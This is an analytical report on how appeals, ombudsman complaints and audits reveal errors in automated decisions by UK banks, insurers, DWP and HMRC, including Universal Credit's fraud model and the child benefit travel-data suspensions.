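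In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6048841*, the ombudsman accepted that Kroo's system had "wrongly flagged" a payment but did not uphold the complaint. He reasoned that no fraud system is entirely reliable and that each bank must decide how much risk to take. A stricter system annoys honest customers, while a laxer one leaves the bank refunding stolen money. He examined the bank's terms and how staff resolved the alert, but the decision doesn't explain why a regular payment looked suspicious. Kroo's terms required reasonable grounds for restricting the account, and the ombudsman accepted the software's flag as such grounds. On that reasoning, almost any genuine alert would justify a restriction.

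The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5826587* concerns a mortgage customer whom NatWest refused to lend another £45,000 because he failed its credit scoring. The bank told him only that he could reapply in three to six months, and told the service that it had no information on why he had failed. The ombudsman did not expect NatWest to give him a detailed explanation, since its criteria would interest competitors, but she did expect it to show the service why it had turned him down. She also noted that guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office suggested he had a right to ask for a manual reconsideration, which NatWest never offered.

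The ombudsman upheld the complaint and awarded £500 for distress and inconvenience. The customer had wanted more than £13,000, his estimate of the extra cost of borrowing elsewhere. She didn't award this because she thought a person at NatWest would probably have refused him as well. His credit card debt appeared to have more than doubled in about two years.

Bank of Scotland's automated scorecard rejected a man's credit card application in 2024, but the bank approved it after a manual review. When he asked what had gone wrong, the bank said it didn't know what its automated system took into account. The application material had promised a reason for any refusal, so the ombudsman ordered the bank to pay £100 on top of the £40 it had offered, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5242765*. The ombudsman could not force the bank to reveal its lending criteria. The customer later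 used his data protection rights to request his file. It contained more detail about the refusal, so the bank did hold some of the information it had told him it couldn't provide.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5878101* concerns a driver whose insurer, Acromas, raised his premium by about £300 after he switched to a smaller car. Acromas showed the ombudsman, in confidence, how its "internal pricing algorithms" calculate premiums automatically, but the driver never saw the calculation. The ombudsman concluded that Acromas would have charged any other customer in the same circumstances the same price, and did not uphold the complaint.

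It is unclear from the four decisions whether any of the software used machine learning, and four cases are too few to show how often customers win. But they show that the result of a complaint depends only loosely on the quality of the automated decision. The customer lost the case against Kroo even though its software was wrong. NatWest's refusal was probably right, but the ombudsman still upheld the complaint. The Bank of Scotland customer already had his card and won because of the missing explanation. Using the service's overturn rate to measure software errors would therefore count the NatWest and Bank of Scotland cases as errors and miss the Kroo case.

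### How far ombudsmen defer to a firm's criteria

Ombudsmen defer almost completely to firms on the criteria themselves. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5720066*, RBS had turned down a customer for a £10,000 loan at its online eligibility check. He had wanted somebody to consider his assets and his long history with the bank. The ombudsman held that she could not interfere with the bank's lending criteria or its process for assessing applications, and she thought the automated process was reasonable because it "ensures all customers are treated consistently".

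Ombudsmen do check whether the firm applied its own criteria evenly and to the right facts. Comparing the input with the facts can catch real mistakes. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6098353*, a driver had only reported an incident, but esure recorded it as an accident that was his fault. esure cut his premium to about £2,000 when it recalculated with the correct entry. The same check would probably have found the wrong bank account in Ruth's case.

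A badly designed model is much harder to detect. Suppose a fault in the data used to build an insurer's model leads it to overcharge everyone with a certain job by £200. The insurer passes the test of equal treatment because every customer with that job is overcharged by the same amount. The service would have to compare the model's predictions with actual claims to discover the fault, and nothing in these decisions suggests that ombudsmen do so. The service upheld only 19% of the insurance pricing complaints it dealt with in 2021/22, according to The Independent's *Ombudsman receives complaints over insurance premium rises*.

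The Financial Ombudsman Service treats account closures similarly. In *DRN-5952219*, the ombudsman said that choosing its customers was a commercial decision for Halifax, provided it did not act by mistake or for plainly unfair reasons. Software is often involved before the bank decides to close an account. In *DRN-5898136*, Monzo's systems flagged a customer's £20,000 payment in August 2025. The bank restricted his account, asked him about the payment, and decided to close the account after a review. In *DRN-5917468*, Santander acted on a data match. When a woman applied for a savings account, the bank found a fraud marker against her name in a shared database, refused the application and gave notice on her existing accounts. Its letter advised her to take up any error with the company that runs the database, so a customer in her position has to dispute the record and the closure in different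 places.

Ombudsmen and the service's investigators can disagree about how much a firm must explain. DivideBuy, a lender owned by Zopa Bank, twice refused a man an interest-free loan of about £13,000 for solar panels and told him only that the reason was affordability. An investigator thought it unfair to withhold the full reasoning. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6276717*, the ombudsman reversed that view because disclosing the criteria could harm the lender commercially. Unlike NatWest, DivideBuy had shown the service some evidence of its checks.

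Customers also have fewer protections when a bank's software refuses them at an eligibility check, which RBS runs before a full application. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5954784*, another customer whom RBS automatically refused at this stage argued that the bank had broken an FCA rule requiring lenders to assess creditworthiness properly. The ombudsman answered that there was no loan application to assess. In the £10,000 case, the ombudsman thought RBS would have offered human intervention after a full application, but didn't object to its absence after an eligibility check. These early checks do spare people a mark on their credit file.

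A successful complaint changes little for other customers. When the Financial Ombudsman Service upholds a complaint, it may direct the firm to put things right "for that consumer", as the ombudsman wrote in *DRN-5386606*, a case about a renewal price. In the NatWest case, the bank had to pay £500, but the decision did not order it to offer manual reviews to other applicants. Only the FCA can make a firm change its procedures. The service passes on wider problems through a group that includes the FCA, and the service and the FCA plan regular joint reports on themes in the casework, according to the service's *Our response to the Ethics and Integrity Commission Ombudsman Review* (2026).

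A bill the government introduced in May 2026 may soon give ombudsmen less room to disagree with firms. It would require them to find that a firm acted fairly if it had met its obligations under the relevant FCA rules, in line with the rules' intent. The NatWest customer's award rested partly on data protection guidance, which is not an FCA rule. Under the bill, whether a similar customer would still win might depend on what the FCA's rules require lenders to explain. The service has asked the FCA to clarify this.

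### Why the share upheld fell from 34% to 30%

The service's overturn rate fell from 34% in 2024/25 to 30% in 2025/26. This doesn't show that banks and insurers, or their software, made better decisions.

Complaints about car loans have lowered the Financial Ombudsman Service's overall overturn rate. Tens of thousands of people complained that lenders had paid commission to the dealers who arranged their loans, a dispute unrelated to automation. Legal uncertainty delayed most of these cases, but the service went ahead with those where it could already see that the lender had not treated the borrower unfairly. Between October and December 2025 it closed more than 7,000 of them, all in the lenders' favour. The service reported an overturn rate of 27% for that quarter, or 31% without these cases. The gap was the same size in April to June 2026, at 26% and 30%. The cases still waiting may be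 stronger, so the overall rate could jump when the service decides them.

The service also changed who brings complaints when it began charging claims companies and law firms in April 2025. They pay £250 for each case beyond the first ten a year, and for the first year the service refunded £175 if the customer won. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service, representatives of any kind, including friends and family, brought 45% of cases between April and June 2025. A year later they brought 10%, and professional representatives brought 3%. The 2025 share was unusually high because the service was still processing a rush of car loan cases from the changeover to charging.

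The service's review of the charges gives separate rates for cases with and without a professional, leaving out car loan commission:

| | Cases, 2024/25 | Upheld | Cases, 2025/26 | Upheld (first three quarters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brought by professionals | 85,230 | 25% | 7,117 | 37% |
| Brought directly | 156,533 | 35% | 178,215 | 30% |

The service concludes that professionals now choose and prepare their cases more carefully. That is probably right, though some said they were dropping low-value cases, which are not always weak. Part of the rise in the uphold rate, from 25% to 37%, may also reflect a fall in abandoned cases. Clients of professionals abandoned 19% of cases in 2024/25 and 1% the year after. If the service counts abandoned and withdrawn cases as not upheld, the uphold rate among decided cases rose less, from about 39% to 46%.

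The fall in the success rate of direct cases is harder to explain. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, the drop in weak professional cases would have raised the combined rate from about 31% to 35%, but it ended up around 30%. People who would once have hired a claims company may now bring weak cases themselves, but that can't account for the whole fall. Even if all 21,700 extra direct cases had failed, the direct rate would have fallen only to about 31%. The comparison may also be premature. About a quarter of the direct cases from 2025/26 were still open when the service drew up the figures, compared with 1% of those from the year before, and the open ones may turn out better for customers.

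Changes in procedure can also affect the rate. In September 2025 the service gave its caseworkers fixed sequences of questions for three common kinds of case, including unaffordable credit card lending, to make their answers more consistent. Some years earlier, when it had a long queue, it proposed excluding complaints that firms settled before its first opinion from the firms' published rates, according to its *We're consulting on a temporary proposed change*.

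### Does "upheld" mean that the customer won?

Academics at the University of Warwick argued in 2024 that the published rates overstate how often customers succeed. They examined about 100 cases and found that the service had counted some as successes even though it had essentially rejected the complaint and awarded either nothing extra or a token sum of around £50 to £300. They estimated the real success rate for 2023/24 at about 24%, compared with the official 37% (Tuahene, 2024, *FOS rejects claim it inflates complaint success rate*). By that estimate, about a third of the customers who officially won got little or nothing of what they had asked for.

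The service "strongly" rejected the findings. It objected that the academics had looked at just 99 cases, less than 0.05% of its yearly caseload, and that even an unwelcome answer gives people clarity. The percentage is largely irrelevant, because an estimate's precision depends on the number of cases sampled and hardly at all on the size of the caseload. With 99 randomly chosen cases, an estimate of 24% would have a wide margin of error, about eight points, but 37% would still fall outside it.

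How the academics chose their cases matters more. Tuahene adds that the service resolves some complaints informally without publishing them on its website. Any sample taken from the website would therefore over-represent disputes that reached an ombudsman and miss customers who got what they wanted earlier. Some remedies also involve no money. A corrected credit file may be worth far more than £300 to someone whom lenders' software keeps refusing, but a measure based on compensation would count it as zero.

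Still, the decisions on automated lending fit the Warwick description. NatWest's customer received less than 4% of what he first asked for, and Bank of Scotland's customer received £100 and no explanation from the bank. Both complaints count as "upheld", which the service defines as a change in outcome in the complainant's favour.

### Complaints written with AI

AI is more visible in complainants' correspondence than in the subjects of their complaints. From a small early sample, the service estimated that AI had probably contributed to as many as 35% of replies to its investigators' initial assessments. This figure excludes the original complaints, and people who reply at length are likely to be those who disagree with the assessment.

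In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Harris (2026), the service's chief operating officer, writes that AI can help people who struggle with written English or find it hard to organise an account of what happened. Some of them might not otherwise have complained. But other submissions are long and incoherent, or cite laws and past ombudsman decisions that don't exist, and caseworkers have to check each reference. The worst examples come from professionals, some of whom have sent about 200 pages in response to a provisional decision of six to eight pages.

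The service also reports that in some types of case, heavy use of AI has made people more entrenched and more likely to demand a final decision. The annual report records more referrals to ombudsmen in 2025/26 but does not attribute the increase to AI. If the pattern continues, more weak cases will reach the final stage, and the share of final decisions that favour customers could fall even if firms' behaviour does not change.

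AI-written complaints could also mislead researchers who search the decisions for words such as "algorithm". A chatbot asked to challenge a loan refusal may well add a paragraph on automated decision-making, even if the bank used none, and the ombudsman might then repeat the point when summarising the complaint. A rise in complaints that mention AI would therefore be weak evidence that firms' software had got worse, unless the firms' files confirmed what the software did.

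## Universal Credit and the benefits tribunals in Britain

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses software with fixed rules to calculate each month's Universal Credit payment, and a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for advance payments. Few mistakes by either reach a tribunal.

### Mandatory reconsideration and the First-tier Tribunal

Since 2013, claimants have normally had to ask DWP for an internal review, called a "mandatory reconsideration", before they can appeal. They usually have one month to request it. *You reap what you code* (Mears and Howes, 2023), a study for the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), explains that staff should accept most requests made up to a year late if the claimant gives a reason. If DWP keeps its decision, it issues a notice, which the claimant sends with an appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, the lowest level of the tribunal system.

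Claimants have to go through this stage only if the original decision notice told them so, which few of them are likely to know. In PP, a 2020 case, DWP had announced a Universal Credit decision in the claimant's online journal without that information, and the Upper Tribunal held that the claimant could appeal straight away.

A missing notice can also stop an appeal, as the Upper Tribunal's decision in *AP v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2025) shows. A man disputed how DWP had treated his housing costs when it changed his Universal Credit award. DWP declined to issue a reconsideration notice, saying the dispute involved a "policy issue". The First-tier Tribunal decided it had no power to hear the case without the notice and struck it out.

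The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. Judge Wikeley reasoned that DWP must have considered whether to change its decision and decided not to, so a reconsideration had taken place. The First-tier Tribunal should have waived the requirement for a notice, and a new panel had to hear the appeal. The ruling binds the First-tier Tribunal in later cases. But it doesn't help a claimant who gives up after a strike-out, and the case will appear as closed in the tribunal's figures although nobody examined the housing costs.

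### Overturn rates with and without software

Between April and June 2026, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal closed 31,000 appeals about benefits and child support. It closed 20,000 of them at a hearing and overturned the original decision in 60% of those. The rate varied by benefit:

| Benefit | Overturned at hearing | A year earlier | How DWP decides |
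|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Independence Payment | 67% | 66% | An official decides after an assessment |
| Disability Living Allowance | 59% | 60% | An official decides |
| Employment and Support Allowance | 46% | 45% | An official decides, often after an assessment |
| Universal Credit | 45% | 48% | Software calculates payments, and officials decide many of the facts behind them |

Personal Independence Payment has the highest overturn rate even though people make nearly all of its decisions, so a high rate does not show that software was involved. Officials and judges can easily disagree about how far someone can walk or whether they can cook a meal, and at a hearing the judge can ask the claimant directly.

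The Universal Credit figure combines decisions by software and by people. It counts appeals about miscalculated wages together with appeals about whether someone is well enough to work.

Internal review changes many more decisions than the tribunal does. In the quarter to April 2026, DWP completed 91,000 reconsiderations of Personal Independence Payment (PIP) decisions and changed the award in 26% of them, according to Benefits and Work's *PIP assessments continue to get tougher*. That is about 24,000 awards. If PIP appeals reach a hearing as often as other appeals, tribunals changed about 9,000 PIP decisions between April and June.

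Many people stop after the internal review. DWP reports that 34% of completed reconsiderations of initial Personal Independence Payment decisions led to an appeal. Since 26% led to a changed decision, a rough estimate is that at least 40 of every 100 people who asked for a reconsideration got no change and did not appeal.

Less evidence is available for Universal Credit. A minister told Parliament that 61,000 reconsiderations were outstanding at the end of October 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2025)), but this figure doesn't measure outcomes. The tribunal closed about 5,600 Universal Credit appeals between April and June 2026. DWP had 8.4 million people on the benefit in January, and every monthly payment statement is a decision, so it makes millions of decisions a month. The minimum error rate proven by appeals is therefore close to zero, and would be even if one payment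 in twenty were wrong.

DWP's yearly estimates of fraud and error, based on checks of a sample of claims, are more informative. Official mistakes led to an estimated £1.2 billion in underpayments in 2024–25, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a parliamentary report. That figure covers all benefits and includes mistakes by local authorities and the tax authority. DWP has not published an analysis of the causes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the £1.2 billion is due to software.

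The tribunal figures are also slow to reflect changes. Appeals closed between April and June were 37 weeks old on average, and the number of open cases had risen by 63% in a year to 129,000. If DWP introduced faulty software today, most of the resulting appeals would reach a hearing in about a year. The tribunal also recently began counting cases withdrawn or struck out on the day of a hearing as closed at the hearing, which may make the published rates slightly lower than the true overturn rate.

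### Two paydays in one month

The monthly Universal Credit calculation involves no machine learning. Employers report wages to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority responsible for the child benefit suspensions. HMRC automatically passes the figures to DWP, whose system adds up the wages a claimant received during a monthly "assessment period" and reduces the benefit accordingly. At the 2023 rates in a specimen statement reproduced by Mears and Howes, a family could take home £344 before losing any benefit, and then lost 55p for every further pound.

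One of CPAG's best-known cases concerned four single mothers, three of them its clients, whose paydays were close to the date on which their assessment periods began. When a payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, the employer paid early, and the system counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next.

At the 2023 rates, a mother taking home £1,000 a month would normally lose £360.80 from each payment, or £721.60 over two months. If both wages fell in one period, she would lose £910.80 in the first month and nothing in the second. She would be £189.20 worse off on the same earnings because she could use the £344 allowance only once. Her income would also swing sharply from month to month.

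An internal review could easily have confirmed these payments, because the wages, dates and arithmetic were all correct. The fault was in the rule, so the women applied for judicial review. The High Court ruled for them in January 2019, and in June 2020 the Court of Appeal held that DWP's failure to provide for such cases was irrational. New regulations in November 2020 allowed DWP to move one of the two wages to a different period. The change also helped people who had never complained, but it took a court case that few claimants could have brought alone.

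Ordinary disputes about wage data often never become formal appeals. A claimant who thinks the HMRC figure is wrong is entitled to a decision from DWP within 14 days and can appeal against it. But Mears and Howes found that staff may simply type the answer into the online journal without mentioning a right of appeal. In one reply that they reconstruct, an official checks the disputed figure against the same feed it came from, confirms that the feed shows £2,222.45 paid on 31 August, and explains which period the next wage will fall into.

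Even formal decisions can be hard to recognise. DWP puts many of them in the journal as attached files, among routine messages about things like childcare receipts. Claimants can't filter the journal to find them. One claimant told the researchers that his letter gave him a month from "the date on this letter" to respond, but had no date on it.

### The model that flags advance payments

New claimants can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives, and repay it later. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25. It used to require a face-to-face appointment before paying an advance. After DWP began accepting applications online, the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, and DWP introduced several new checks, including the model.

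The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score each request for a Universal Credit advance for risk of fraud, and staff decide the requests it flags. DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that these staff are not told that the model made the referral. They also receive some requests chosen at random. Even in cases the model selected, their refusals are therefore closer to ordinary human decisions than to decisions made with a risk score on the screen. This should make staff less likely to refuse someone just because the model flagged the request.

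DWP's top official told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, calculates that this is about 2,300 rejections a year, less than 0.2% of the number of advances paid. DWP did not tell Trendall whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model. It credits its checks as a whole with reducing advance fraud from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. Those ranges overlap so much that the real fall could be small.

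DWP counts a flag as correct if the member of staff refused the payment. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP reports that flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent by this measure as requests in a random sample. It describes the sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". Presumably this means that DWP sampled the same fraction of each group, so that the sample resembles requests in general. If the sample were half high-risk and half low-risk, the ratio could not exceed 2.

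The number of wrong flags can't be calculated from the ratio of 2.9 alone, because it also depends on how common fraud is. If 5% of all requests were fraudulent, 14.5% of flags would be correct, and for 2,300 justified refusals a year the model would also flag about 13,600 genuine applicants. If only 1% were fraudulent, it would flag about 77,000. DWP's estimate of the money lost to fraud and error is wide enough to be consistent with either rate. The department withheld the scale of the model's use from the transparency record, saying that disclosure could help criminals.

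### Who the model flags

The fairness assessment covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how likely the model was to flag applicants from different groups, and how likely staff were to refuse the advance to applicants it had flagged. A value of 1 means the same likelihood as in the comparison group.

| Applicants | Compared with | Flagged | Refused after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
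| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to be flagged, but staff refused about the same share of flagged requests in both groups. This could mean that the flags were equally reliable for both, and that the model found more fraud among requests made in the names of non-UK nationals because there was more to find. DWP points out that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, which may include their nationality. But if the same share of flags is wrong in both groups, a non-UK national is also more than twice as likely to face a needless check. Similar refusal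 rates also show similar reliability only if staff judged both groups equally well. If staff were quicker to refuse non-UK nationals, the flags on that group were less reliable than the refusal rates suggest.

The results for older applicants are harder to defend. Applicants aged 45 and over were flagged more often than those aged 35 to 44, and the flags were less often correct. The 35–44 group is the baseline, although some accounts put the threshold at 35. The figure of 49 for people over 65 may be unreliable because it comes from only 0.1% of the requests studied. The figures for people aged 55 to 65 don't have that problem.

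DWP treats a result as good if the rates at which the model flags a group and staff refuse it are both higher, or both lower, than for the comparison group. Both rates were lower for couples than for single people, so DWP had no concerns about couples. But the model flagged couples nearly as often as single people, while staff refused them only about a quarter as often, so a flag on a couple was much more likely to be wrong. A test that also compared the sizes of these differences would have caught this.

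Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP could test, because too few of the flagged applicants had answered its optional questions about others, such as ethnicity and disability. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination but promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. The figures in the table predate that decision. On 10 July 2026 DWP wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness. The committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) in September.

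The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, also examined the model and closed its inquiry in August 2026 without further action. The IMA explains in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that DWP showed it classified information and satisfied it that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This is consistent with the figure of 2.27, because a model that doesn't use nationality can still flag foreigners more often if it uses details that tend to differ between the groups, such as how long someone has lived at an address. The IMA saw information that no claimant could get through an appeal, but the public can't check its conclusion.

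### Why a cleared applicant leaves no appeal record

Suppose the model flags a genuine request for an advance from a 58-year-old who has just lost his job. A member of staff checks the details and approves it, and the money arrives the next day. Even that delay matters if he has no money for food or the electricity meter. One day is the median delay for people whom the model flags and staff then approve.

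The man has nothing to appeal against, because DWP gave him what he asked for. He could complain about the one-day delay, but few people probably would, and DWP received only 3,930 complaints about the whole of Universal Credit in the last quarter of 2025.

If staff refuse the advance, DWP says the applicant can appeal "as standard", with no separate process for decisions involving the model. The applicant can also ask again, and someone who needs money this week may well prefer that to a tribunal.

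A DWP spokesperson told Trendall that "Real people always make the final call." By DWP's account, this is true of refusals that follow a flag, but the fairness assessment refers to advances that are "approved automatically", so software alone approves some requests.

In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and what the outcomes were for different groups. The department gave no figures and answered that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). This may be accurate, but it leaves out the advances model, which refers requests to staff for a decision on payment.

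DWP is now testing AI on a much larger operation. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that a model is helping to choose claims for Targeted Case Review, in which staff check whether existing claims are correct. The department says staff will make all decisions. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that DWP did not use algorithmic risk scores to select these cases (Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024)). The programme had saved £581 million from 1.15 million reviews, according to Beyond the Vote, more than a hundred times what the advances model saved.

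A review can end in a lower award or a debt, and the claimant can challenge either, so some wrong decisions should eventually reach the tribunal.

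## Two benefit systems re-examined case by case: UK child benefit and Michigan unemployment insurance

Agencies rarely review decisions that nobody challenged, but two did so after public criticism. HMRC, the UK tax authority, rechecked nearly all of the 23,794 child benefit payments it had suspended in 2025, and Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed more than 62,000 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. In both cases, software compared sets of records using fixed rules, not machine learning, and the agency acted on the mismatches.

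### Matching child benefit claims to flights

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but may not have to confirm this again until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a family emigrates. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find these families with travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

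HMRC sent the Home Office claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office returned a list of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed a few groups, such as government employees posted overseas, and opened enquiries into the rest. It stopped each payment immediately and sent a letter asking for proof of residence. Claimants who didn't reply within a month could lose the benefit altogether.

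The travel records came mainly from details that airlines submit before departure, so someone who booked a flight and stayed at home could appear to have left. The Home Office had no border records of people leaving the UK to check this against, and its data-sharing system held no border records of people entering. The match also covered only flights, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned.

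HMRC knew that the records could not show where anyone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, for signs of a current British job. This check removed 527 of the 4,183 matches that HMRC investigated. HMRC stopped payments to the other 3,656 claimants, and 1,411 of them (39%) turned out to be eligible. HMRC considered this a good result because about half of its other child benefit enquiries found nothing wrong.

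The experienced staff were not yet available when HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, so it used temporary staff. HMRC decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office also searched five years of travel rather than 12 months, which HMRC noticed only later. The longer period made it more likely that a parent would lose payments because of an absence that ended before the child was born.

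The missing payroll check explains only some of the wrongful suspensions. By April 2026, HMRC had cleared 14,156 of the 23,794 claimants, and 5,327 of those cleared (38%) were cleared through a late payroll check. If HMRC had removed those 5,327 at the start, it would have suspended 18,467 payments, and at least 8,829 of those suspensions (48%) would still have been wrong. This is a rough estimate, since the late check was simpler than the pilot's and more favourable to claimants.

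HMRC maintains that its staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment, which would mean these were not automated decisions. But its procedure was to suspend payment whenever it opened an enquiry, so staff had little to judge at that stage.

### Six counts of the same suspensions

HMRC's count of the people it had cleared rose, fell and rose again:

| Position | Cleared, as first published | Ineligible | Still open | Cleared, as later revised |
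|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 3,673 (15%) | not given | not given | 2,500 |
| 30 November 2025 | 14,994 (63%) | 1,019 | 7,781 | 10,800 |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 (71%) | 1,109 | about 5,600 | 12,800 |
| Reported on 13 March 2026 | about 13,700 (58%) | about 9,600 | about 500 | 13,700 |
| April 2026 | 14,156 (59%) | 9,010 | 628 | 14,100 |
| 27 July 2026 | about 14,400 (61%) | about 9,300 | about 100 | 14,400 |

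The November jump came when HMRC ran the late payroll check and began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025) gave the 63% figure and described these people as "confirmed to be eligible".

The 71% for December instead counts everyone whose payments had resumed, whether or not HMRC had confirmed they were eligible, according to *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026). HMRC restarted thousands of payments automatically because payroll records showed a British job, without asking for proof of residence. The National Audit Office therefore lists those 5,327 people separately from the 8,829 whom HMRC confirmed as eligible, and its 59% combines the two groups. Its press statement also says that "over 8000" genuine claimants lost payments, which seems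 to leave out everyone the payroll check cleared.

But this difference in meaning probably doesn't explain most of the fall from 71% to 58%. The Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) reports that HMRC found errors in its own records and had counted cases that it assessed but never opened. The revised figures in the table's last column, from a letter to MPs by HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), are about 4,200 below the original figures for both November and December. If HMRC had been resuming payments and later finding the claimants ineligible, the gap would probably have grown in December, when it resumed another 2,000. The constant gap looks more like the result of miscounting a single block of cases.

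The number of claimants found ineligible rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 two months later. In January, HMRC had told MPs that the people in the open cases had not answered its letters or calls, and that it assumed they had left the country. Most of the ineligibility findings were therefore probably based on a failure to reply. Appeals Centre Europe also decided cases by default, but in the user's favour, when a platform sent nothing. People who have emigrated have little reason to reply to HMRC, but a parent still living in the UK who never received the letter would also be counted as ineligible.

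For April, the National Audit Office reported 9,010 ineligible claimants and HMRC reported 9,500. The figures are consistent because HMRC was reconsidering 507 cases at the claimants' request, which the auditors treated as open but HMRC still counted as ineligible.

The best estimate is therefore that about 60% of the suspensions were wrong. This may be too high, because the auditors think accepting confirmation by telephone made it easier to pass, or too low, because some of the people who did not reply were probably eligible. Before the launch, HMRC estimated that the scheme would affect less than 1% of eligible child benefit recipients. That was also correct, since 14,400 people are about 0.2% of 6.9 million.

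### Who lost payments

Families in Northern Ireland fared worst. Many had flown out of Belfast but returned through Dublin, where the Home Office has no access to airport data, and driven home across the open land border. HMRC suspended payments to 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, of whom 744 (90%) were eligible. Dunton reports that an HMRC director said the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, too few to reveal the problem.

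But these families account for only about 5% of the wrong suspensions. *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted*, from The Detail, the Northern Irish news site that first exposed the errors, describes other cases. One woman lost her benefit over a trip to Norway she never took because the wedding she was going to was called off. Another missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis. A third turned back when her child had a seizure at the departure gate.

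HMRC believed that a single parent in east Yorkshire was living in Spain, but she had no passport and had never been there. She thought its letter was a scam and ignored it until a payment failed to arrive. HMRC restored her benefit within a week of her contacting it. If she had not noticed the missing payment, she might have become one of the 9,300. Home Office databases had previously mixed up strangers' records, so her case may resemble that of Ruth, whose benefit claim failed because of another woman's savings.

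The payroll check can't protect people who are self-employed or living on benefits. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that they make up most of the cases.

HMRC also made it hard for eligible people to prove their case. It used a 14-page form with 73 questions that it had not tested on anyone. HMRC sent the form to anyone whose recorded trip was to a country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), whatever their nationality. It believes most claimants were in this group but couldn't give the auditors a number.

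### What complaints and appeals would have shown

HMRC told the auditors that complaints about child benefit as a whole did not increase, so complaint statistics gave no warning of the errors. Telephone calls rose from 403 in the week of 22 September to 3,205 in the week of 27 October. HMRC had expected more calls because it was opening more enquiries, but calls also doubled as a share of open enquiries, from 8% to 16%.

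HMRC realised around the middle of October that something was wrong, as calls increased and MPs passed on constituents' problems. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week. *The Detail* and *The Guardian* then showed that the problem extended well beyond Northern Ireland. HMRC began applying the payroll check at the end of the month and stopped opening new enquiries.

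Appeals would have revealed few of the wrong suspensions. A claimant could ask for a mandatory reconsideration only once HMRC had decided to end the benefit. Nearly all the eligible families got their payments back before that stage, so they don't appear in the reconsideration figures. Between March and July 2026, the number of ineligible claimants fell by about 300 as HMRC reconsidered cases. Those reversals amount to roughly 1% of all suspensions. When HMRC checked every case, it found that 61% of the suspensions were wrong.

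The gap was smaller in the pilot. According to The Detail, claimants later overturned about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility. In a letter that the Treasury Committee (2025) published in November, HMRC said that nearly three-quarters of the pilot's enquiries had found ineligible claimants. Seven months later, the auditors put the share at 61%, and the overturned findings would explain the fall. If the 14% figure is right, claimants overturned about 10% of the pilot's suspensions, compared with the 39% that were wrong.

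Compensation was rarer still. HMRC offered to reimburse people who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200. HMRC cited this low figure to the auditors as a sign of how claimants had experienced the scheme. But people had to ask for the money, and parents who got their missing payments back after several anxious weeks may not have known about the offer or thought it worth pursuing.

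### The relaunched scheme

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the payroll check restored as the first step. The Home Office added sea and rail journeys to the match. HMRC excluded cases where the child was born after the parent's absence, and people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. Claimants now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payment, so an eligible parent who answers in time loses no money even if the match was wrong.

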